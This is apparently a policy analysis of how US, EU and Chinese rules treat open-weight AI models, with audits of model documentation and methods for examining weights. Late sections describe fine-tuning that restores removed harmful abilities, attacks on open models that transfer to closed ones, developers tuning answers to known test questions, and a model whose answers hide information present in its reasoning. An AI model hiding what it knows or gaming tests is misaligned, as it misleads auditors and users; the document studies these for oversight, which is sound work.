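SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer applies mitigations, but unlike the EU's code of practice, it does not require stronger safeguards for an open release. A large developer could test its model while it still refuses harmful requests, publish a summary of the results and release the weights on the same day. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Presenting those results as the risk of publishing the weights might be misleading,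 but the act exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

The definition of risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source, such as a textbook, is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss its model's help with a weapon by arguing that people could get the same information from a rival's open-weight model they have already downloaded.

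Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file reports, so hosting companies and victims of an open-weight model's misuse can submit evidence. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents.

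Companies that modify an open model appear to have no duties, because fine-tuning rarely takes enough compute to make them frontier developers.

California's legislature recognised that a compute threshold could miss dangerous models, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account the views of the open-source community and whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. Outsiders often can't verify this for an open-weight model if its developer withholds the number of training tokens. The legislature would have to enact any change the department recommends.

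An older California law, Assembly Bill 2013, does apply to models such as K3 and V4-Pro. In force since January 2026, it requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. It has no compute threshold and applies even if the model is free. Like the EU's training summary, this summary provides some of the information missing from the weights. But developers may give the amount of data in general ranges, which may be too coarse to show whether K3's training used more than 10^25 operations.

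### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended act drops the bar on deployment and instead requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline does little to improve reporting on open-weight models, because it runs from the time the developer learns of the incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

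Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before Congress took up the subject in June 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). By September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois with California and New York as states whose frontier safety laws a federal bill would displace.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. It keeps California's threshold of 10^26 operations and most of California's definitions, and adds outside audits and a federal power to stop a release. It sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it. The figures in the table come from the bill and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

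| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published frontier AI framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular reports on the risks of internal use |
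| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

An auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate as ensuring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An open-weight developer could point to benefits that a closed one can't offer, such as independent research on the weights, but it would also have to count the risk from people who remove the safeguards.

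The revenue tests fit companies that sell access to their models. A developer that gives its weights away could spend billions on training, earn less than 50 million dollars and stay in the lowest tier, where it would need no framework and no auditor. Meta or Alibaba could not stay in that tier, because their revenue from other businesses counts.

The federal bill has no exemption for open-weight models. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change is significant enough to call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that already offers a model as a service would then have to publish a second transparency report when it releases the weights. If K3 were above the threshold, Moonshot would have had to publish one report on 16 July and another eleven days later. Under SB 53, developers set out in their own frameworks when a modified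 model needs a new report. The federal rule is better suited to open models, because a risk assessment for a hosted service does not show what happens when users control the model.

As in California, however, the report may appear at the same time as the weights. The bill requires no waiting period between the two, so outsiders might not learn what the developer had tested in time to object before the release.

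The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk could also favour later open releases. California refers to expert-level help with a weapon, while the federal bill refers to help "that is not publicly available". If one open-weight model can already guide someone through a step in making a pathogen, the developer of the next could argue that the same help is now public and that its own release adds no risk. But elsewhere the bill keeps California's rule that information from another foundation model does not count as publicly accessible. The two clauses support different readings, so regulators or courts would have to decide whether a developer is responsible for the total risk or only the marginal risk.

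Another weakness is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the compute threshold at least every two years, could raise it but not lower it. The bill also has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. As training methods improve, more open-weight models could match today's frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could not include them.

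States could not fill this gap, because the bill as introduced would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bar would apply to any AI model, including those too small for the federal duties. A state could not require the developer of V4-Flash to publish a risk assessment, even though federal law would not require one either. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the single national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

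### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Violations would carry penalties of up to 10 million dollars a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

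An order could apply to particular "means or channels of access", so the Secretary could let a developer keep offering its model as a service while forbidding it to publish the weights. Of the American laws and bills discussed here, this provision comes closest to a targeted control on open release. It would apply only to the most serious cases, since the risk must be present or impending.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover versions fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, which might include a hosting company that works with the developer. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and runs them independently, so an order works best if issued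 before the weights are released.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day of its introduction. In September, Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan then began to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that her version, as summarized on 19 November, would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal one. The new text had not come out by the end of that month. Such a rule might allow a state to set a lower threshold that covers today's open-weight models. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors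 will have to introduce it again.

### An exemption for "fully open-source" models

Another federal bill is based on the public's interest in how developers make their models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), which Don Beyer introduced in March with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write disclosure rules. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, developers would summarise their training data sources, describe how they govern that data, state the computing power they used and explain a model's purposes and limits. They would also describe the precautions built into a model for questions on subjects such as weapons, elections and medical care.

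Its coverage is much wider than the FRONTIER Act's. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a model with at least a billion parameters would be covered if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or posed significant risks to security, civil rights or public health. A popular open-weight model could therefore be covered because of its downloads alone, regardless of its training compute.

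The bill exempts "a fully open-source model" from the FTC's rules. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the FTC would set the test for the exemption. If a permissive licence on the weights were enough, DeepSeek could release V4-Pro without describing its training data, and the exemption would remove the duty to disclose where the public most needs it. If the FTC adopted the Open Source Initiative's definition, neither V4-Pro nor K3 would qualify. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models probably would, because the institute publishes their training data and code along with the weights.

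The narrower reading fits the bill's text better, because the bill uses the word "fully" and counts downloads as well as users. Counting downloads would make little sense if every downloadable model were exempt. The narrower reading also makes the exemption easier to defend than the EU's, since a fully open release already supplies most of what the FTC would ask about data and training. Such a release would not necessarily include the account of precautions on dangerous subjects, but Congress could exempt fully open models from the questions about data and still require that account.

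The White House's August 2026 framework for testing advanced models has a broader exemption, which covers all open-weight models, including those whose developers disclose nothing about their data. Developers cannot recall weights once they release them, so on timing alone, a testing programme that had to choose between open and closed models should test the open ones first. However, open models arguably need official testing less, because anyone can examine them once they are public.

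### What developers can redact

A full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack might help an attacker, so the laws let developers remove sensitive passages from what they publish. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, developers may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

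The FRONTIER Act also lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts under the general reporting rules, so the regulator can see dangerous details that the public knows exist but cannot read. Redactions to verifiers' reports must be reasonably necessary, and federal or state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review any they consider too broad.

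A developer cannot redact a model's weights the way it redacts a report, because the model's knowledge of a pathogen is spread over billions of numbers that also encode ordinary biology. The developer can try to keep that knowledge out during training or suppress it afterwards, but it must do so before release, and the change affects every user. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 while redacting from its report the questions that drew out dangerous answers, and then publish the weights of a model that gives those answers to anyone who finds similar questions.

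Published weights can also reduce the harm from excessive redaction. If a developer hides a poor test result by citing public safety, outsiders who have the weights can run a similar test. They cannot use the weights to recover redacted information about the developer's decisions, such as who approved the release or what warnings staff gave. Redacting the description of a safeguard protects little when attackers can study the safeguard in the model itself.

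### China's rules for services and models

Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and China's binding rules apply mainly to services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop models without offering the public such a service. It is therefore unclear whether the Measures cover uploading weights, but a company that downloads V4-Pro and builds a public chatbot for Chinese users becomes a provider with its own duties.

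A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and respect intellectual property. During an inspection, they must also explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their rules for labelling it, and how their algorithms work. Because Moonshot runs a public service, Chinese regulators can demand to know how much training data it used for K3, which outsiders do not know. The measures do not require Moonshot to tell anyone else.

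The technical details come from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, from February 2024, set numerical tests:

- In a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.
- In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
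- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer.

A national standard built on these requirements took effect in November 2025. The requirements list 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights. They do not focus on help with weapons, so a model could score high and still have the capabilities that American and European legislators fear most. The tests also measure how a service behaves as its provider runs it, so they do not show whether the model would still refuse the same requests after someone downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them.

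TC260's 2024 document affects open releases indirectly. A company that builds a public service on someone else's foundation model must choose one that has been filed with the authorities. This gives Chinese developers a reason to file the models they publish, and makes it hard to build a Chinese service on an unfiled foreign open-weight model. The document is formally guidance, but providers have to show the authorities an assessment based on it.

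China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require services to mark AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden metadata, and require online platforms to check for them. But someone who runs an open-weight model offline can produce content without either.

TC260 deals with open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2025. The framework warns that flaws in an open foundation model can spread to systems built on it, and that open release can help criminals train harmful models. The framework is advisory and sets no penalties for developers who ignore it.

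China is still preparing a general AI law. A 2024 draft by a group of Chinese legal scholars, which has no official force, would reduce or waive the liability of those who provide open-source AI for free. This is nearly the opposite of SB 1047's approach, which would have made developers share responsibility for what others built from their weights.

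## What audits of published documentation have found

The EU exempts open models from some of its documentation duties on the theory that an open release is already transparent. Audits have found that developers of open-weight models do disclose more than developers of closed ones about a model's design, and somewhat more about the data and computing used to build it. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential open-weight developers, have disclosed much less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about risks and about what happens after release. Most of these audits check whether a developer has published something, not whether it is true.

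### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers upload models for anyone to download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the site's 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026. The researchers looked for a model card, a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. They also searched the cards for safety-related words.

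| What the documentation includes | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card in any form | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Fields specifically about safety | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Almost every popular model has a model card, but the safety sections are often thin. Many warn that the model may produce harmful content without describing what the developer tested or how the safeguards failed. Few cards identify in any standard way which other models were used to develop the model, for example to generate its training data. Without that information, a company that builds on the model can't tell whether the model's refusals come from the developer's own safety training or from imitating another company's model.

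The low figure for use policies depends partly on a coding decision. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have nearly doubled the share, to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right, since someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face could easily miss it. Most Qwen models also carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants the freedoms that the policy is meant to limit.

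The 85% figure for licences is probably too generous. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, 2026) audited 6,664 models and found that 95.8% lacked the required licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and the copyright information. A label such as "MIT" implies that users may do almost anything with a model, but Jewitt argues that their legal rights depend on the licence files and notices. This matters because the EU's exemption applies only if the developer has granted those rights.

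In a sample of 500 popular models, Chae and colleagues found that the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a model's card contained. The developer's identity mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many such words, and Qwen's contained few. Because the sample included only popular models, it can't show whether they are better documented than obscure ones. They may well be, since fewer than half of models had a card at all in an earlier survey by Liang and colleagues, which *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites.

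Counting keywords is also a poor way to measure how much a card explains. The search terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities counts as discussing weapons risks. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, even in instructions for setting up a software environment. "Synthetic" counts towards abusive content, although in a model card it usually describes training data. The finding that 256 of the 500 cards discuss weapons risks is therefore almost certainly much too high. The list also omits "jailbreak", "refusal" and "red team", which a developer would need in any serious account of safety testing. Such a noisy measure could easily hide a modest link between popularity and good documentation.

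References to the AI Act on Hugging Face are no more informative. *Studying AI Act Mentions* found that publishers who mention the Act usually claim to comply with it, classify their model's risk or pass responsibility to users, often in a couple of sentences. They seldom explain how they comply. Some may wrongly assume that uploading a model to Hugging Face is enough to qualify for the open-source exemption.

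### Open and closed developers compared

The Hugging Face survey covers only open-weight models, so it can't show whether their developers disclose more than others. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that has scored AI companies since 2023, includes both open-weight developers and others. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

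The average score was 41 out of 100. The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged about 50, and the eight with closed ones about 35. But the open group's lead comes from IBM, which scored 95, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which scored 66. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30, so open weights don't guarantee a high score. They aren't necessary for one either, since Writer, which sells a closed model to businesses, came second overall.

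The totals also don't show that the companies differ in which topics they disclose. The table shows averages of Wan and colleagues' scores for two groups of companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in one, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the other) on the topics closest to what legislators want to know.

| Topic | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta (open) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|
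| **How the developer made the model** | | |
| Sources of training data | 22% | 22% |
| Size and composition of training data | 20% | 0% |
| Training compute, energy and hardware | 26% | 4% |
| Architecture and basic properties | 75% | 8% |
| **What the model can do** | | |
| Capabilities and their evaluation | 50% | 25% |
| **How the developer manages risk** | | |
| Risks and their evaluation | 13% | 47% |
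| Safeguards in the model | 7% | 67% |
| **What happens after release** | | |
| Usage data | 0% | 27% |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | 10% | 57% |

The open developers' largest lead is on architecture, which is hard to hide from anyone who has the weights. The two groups are equally transparent about the sources of their training data, which the weights do not reveal. Of the six developers, only the three open ones disclosed how much data they used. None of the six disclosed the compute used for the final training run, though outsiders can estimate it for an open-weight model if its developer gives the number of training tokens.

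Closed developers disclose far more about risk than open developers do. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results when the models came out. Closed developers also have more to report about use, because they can see how their models are used, but that explains only part of their lead on monitoring. Any developer can publish a way for outsiders to report flaws or promise not to sue researchers who look for them.

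Some of the difference may come from how the researchers collected the information. Google, Meta and OpenAI prepared their own reports for the index, while the researchers compiled the reports on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic from public sources. Companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher. But Anthropic outscored all three open developers without preparing one, so the collection method can't explain the whole gap.

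The index is also getting old. It covers flagship models as of May 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4, but in October 2026 Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as the latest edition. The average score had fallen to 40 from 58 the year before, but Exame rightly urges caution about the comparison. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

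### Published plans for catastrophic risk

Risk thresholds are a central part of a frontier AI framework. They define how dangerous a model must be before the developer adds safeguards or decides not to release it. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies disclosed such thresholds. Of the six that did not, they name Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are open developers, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, whose flagship models were closed. The sixth could belong to either group, so two or three of the five open developers disclosed thresholds, compared with four or five of the eight closed ones.

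Those shares are close, but they include companies far from the frontier. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta have all published frameworks. The Chinese companies behind the strongest open-weight models disclosed less in 2025, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek disclosed any thresholds. Z.AI has since helped to write a risk management framework for open-weight models. California's law does little to close this gap in disclosure, because its compute threshold excludes most open-weight models.

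A developer can publish a framework and later weaken it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ in its 2026 AI Safety Index. Its evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A count of published frameworks therefore measures disclosure but not how strict the rules are.

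### Summaries of training data under the AI Act

The EU requires developers of both open and closed models to publish a summary of their training content, using the same template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns that template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives a contact address and whether it names the crawler it used to collect web pages. Each check earns full, half or no credit, and important checks count for more. Each summary gets a transparency grade, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which covers how easily people can find and understand the information.

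In January 2026 they could find only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

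Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, ranked first because its developers filled in every field, marking those that did not apply. Hugging Face documented SmolLM's public data sources well but left out one field about synthetic data and put that information in another. For Phi-4, Microsoft omitted whole sections and answered a question about its use of public data by stating that it obeys the laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled the document as its legal summary, so its low grades may partly reflect the document's different purpose.

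OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published no training data summary that the researchers could find, although the duty to publish one had applied to new models since August 2025. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argued that if small teams could produce a summary, rich companies could too. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that the large developers were delaying until the European Commission could enforce the duty.

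The timing of later summaries supports that explanation. OpenAI dated its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 29 and 30 July 2026, respectively, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the researchers work, had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here!*). By early December, the lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded, and 46 models without a summary.

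The largest developers now publish summaries, but not good ones:

| Model | Weights | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Open | B+ | A+ |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Open | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Closed | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Closed | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Closed | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Open | D+ | D+ |

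The summaries for Google's open model, Gemma, and its closed model, Gemini, have the same grades. This is the most direct comparison between open and closed models, because one company wrote both summaries. DeepSeek's summary for V4, one of the strongest open-weight models, has a lower transparency grade than the summary for any closed model in the table. Of the 64 graded summaries, only those for Midjourney and Phi-4 have lower transparency grades.

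OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what a C+ and a D+ mean in practice. OpenAI discloses that it trained the model on more than ten trillion tokens of text, on some users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and on data generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Many open-weight developers do not disclose the last of these. But the only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The template asks for the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI gives only types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. A newspaper could learn from the summary how to block OpenAI's crawler, but not whether OpenAI had already used its articles.

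Even a perfect summary would not show whether Kimi K3 is above the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers use the template to report the amount of text in broad bands, and the top band begins at ten trillion tokens. K3 would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens, so Moonshot could tick the correct box without revealing whether K3 had crossed it.

The grades measure how well a developer has filled in the form, not how open the developer is. Bria scored highly partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template asks relatively little about such data. Apertus 1.5 has a lower transparency grade than the original Apertus, although its developers made all of its training data available. Scoring also involves judgement. For the first five documents, one researcher graded each summary and the other checked the result, so the two did not score them independently.

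The tracker's list of missing summaries includes both open and closed models. Google has many entries, and the list also includes OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and several of IBM's Granite 4 models, even though IBM came first in the Transparency Index. The tracker does not list Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi or Z.AI's GLM as either graded or missing, so it does not show whether the developers of some of the most widely used open-weight models have complied.

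### Openwashing

Openwashing means presenting a product as open while withholding much of what would make it open. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes it as a way to exploit the AI Act, in which a company claims the benefits of the open-source exemption but keeps back technical components or documentation, or limits access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences. As a result, the public loses some regulatory protection for little benefit.

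Meta's Llama is the best-known case. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) criticises Meta for presenting an open-weight model as open source while hiding its training data. Audits of Llama 4 support this criticism. Wan and colleagues found that Meta disclosed the size of the dataset but not its mix of languages or subjects, and that it did not release its training code. Chae and colleagues note that the licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy. Llama 4 therefore fails the Open Source Initiative's definition on data, code and licence.

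Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Llama is a case of openwashing because Meta calls it "open source" despite withholding this information. Moonshot also withholds its training data, but it accurately calls Kimi K3 "open weight".

Cerqueira Da Costa expects that regulators may fine blatant openwashing quickly, which is plausible because anyone can compare a licence with the European Commission's guidelines. But the EU's exemption does not require developers to release their data or training code, so a company can engage in openwashing by the Open Source Initiative's standard and still qualify. Technical claims are harder to police than licence terms. A developer can declare that its training compute is below the threshold, and Cerqueira Da Costa argues that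 regulators lack the tools to verify such statements independently.

### Fully open models and the frontier

Apertus shows how much more a developer can release. For the latest version, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative published the weights and the code for training and evaluation under the Apache 2.0 licence. Every training dataset is public, and a spreadsheet lists which version of each the developers used. The initiative also published the EU's training summary and a document on transparency and copyright based on the Code of Practice. An outsider can therefore check the summary against the data, which is impossible for GPT-6 Astra or DeepSeek-V4.

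The release's only restriction is that people must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the weights from Hugging Face, which records their acceptance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* lists sign-up forms as an openwashing technique, but this form hides nothing about how the developers made the model. The Allen Institute for AI takes a similar approach to disclosure with its OLMo models.

Neither family is at the frontier. The largest model in the first Apertus release has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of K3's total. Even if all of them are active for every token, it would have needed about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but other evidence also suggests that these models are behind the frontier. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code, yet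 none of the 16 releases in its comparison meets that standard, so the fully open models were evidently left out. The open-weight models that come closest to the best closed ones, such as K3 and DeepSeek-V4, were released without their training data.

One reason is that training a frontier model costs far more than most public institutions can spend. Another is that some developers can't publish their training data. The Apertus developers could publish everything because they used only public datasets. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on users' conversations and on private data from other companies, and it could not publish the conversations without compromising users' privacy. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from revealing what data they used.

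These obstacles are less serious for a detailed description of the data, which the Open Source Initiative accepts in place of the data itself. IBM, which sells its models, earned every available point for data disclosure in the Transparency Index. But IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at ten million dollars, and a company might not disclose as much about a model that cost a hundred times more.

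## What outsiders can learn by studying the weights

Documentation contains only what a developer chose to write down. Open weights provide transparency that documentation can't, because outsiders can examine the model itself and investigate questions that the developer never considered or would rather not answer. Researchers have used them to study political censorship in Chinese models and to find the mechanism that makes an OpenAI model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. But the methods for examining weights often fail, and a developer who wants to hide something in a model can make it very hard to find. The weights also contain no record of the developer's other models.

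### Queries, internal activity and retraining

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by the access the auditor has. With "black-box" access, auditors can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With "white-box" access, they have the whole model, so they can also read its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) and fine-tune it. The table lists reading and retraining separately because auditors use them to answer different questions.

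| Access | What the auditor does | Questions it can help answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Sends inputs and studies the outputs | Does the model give false, biased or harmful answers to these inputs? | Rare failures and suppressed abilities |
| Internal activity | Reads or alters activations | Does the model contain information that it leaves out of its answers? What causes a refusal? | Anything that current methods can't detect or interpret |
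| Retraining | Fine-tunes a copy and tests it again | What could the model do if someone removed its refusals or trained it further? | Abilities that need more or different training |

Queries can show that a model does something wrong, but not that it never does. There are far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who queries a commercial service also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. With open weights, the auditor can run the model without the filter.

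*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum needed for an informative audit. Queries provide direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but dispute that they are enough.

Open weights also let outsiders learn more from querying a model. The developer of a closed model can hide its written reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it generates. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek's model with its final answers and found that the answers left out sensitive information contained in the reasoning.

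To show what activations add, Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only compare its answers to conservative and liberal users in a limited number of conversations. With the activations, the auditor can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no probe can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and is unlikely to tailor its answers to them. Queries can rarely provide such evidence that a problem is absent. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the model may represent the user's politics in a form that the probe can't read.

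Access to a model's internals also makes it easier to find inputs that cause it to fail. Auditors can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of relying on trial and error. Attackers can do the same, and the attacks they develop on open models can also work on closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were first developed on an open model.

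Fine-tuning matters most for judging an open release, because training on a few new examples can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove. An auditor who fine-tunes a copy gets some idea of what the model could do for users who modify it, while tests of the published version only show how it behaves unmodified.

### What researchers have found in open models

Political content is a main focus of China's standards for public AI services, so it is no surprise that Chinese models censor. But neither the EU's training summary nor California's transparency report has to cover how much a model censors, on which topics or in which languages, so outsiders have had to find out for themselves.

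CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. It asked the model questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. In Chinese, the average was about 26%, similar to the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English it was 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic it was minimal. Someone who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

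CAISI's censorship test only required querying the model, so it would also have worked on a closed model with a public service. The test could not show whether the model lacked information or was suppressing it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) investigated this question in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and selected the ones Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. The final test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include. An uncensored OpenAI model supplied the facts, and a Google model checked them.

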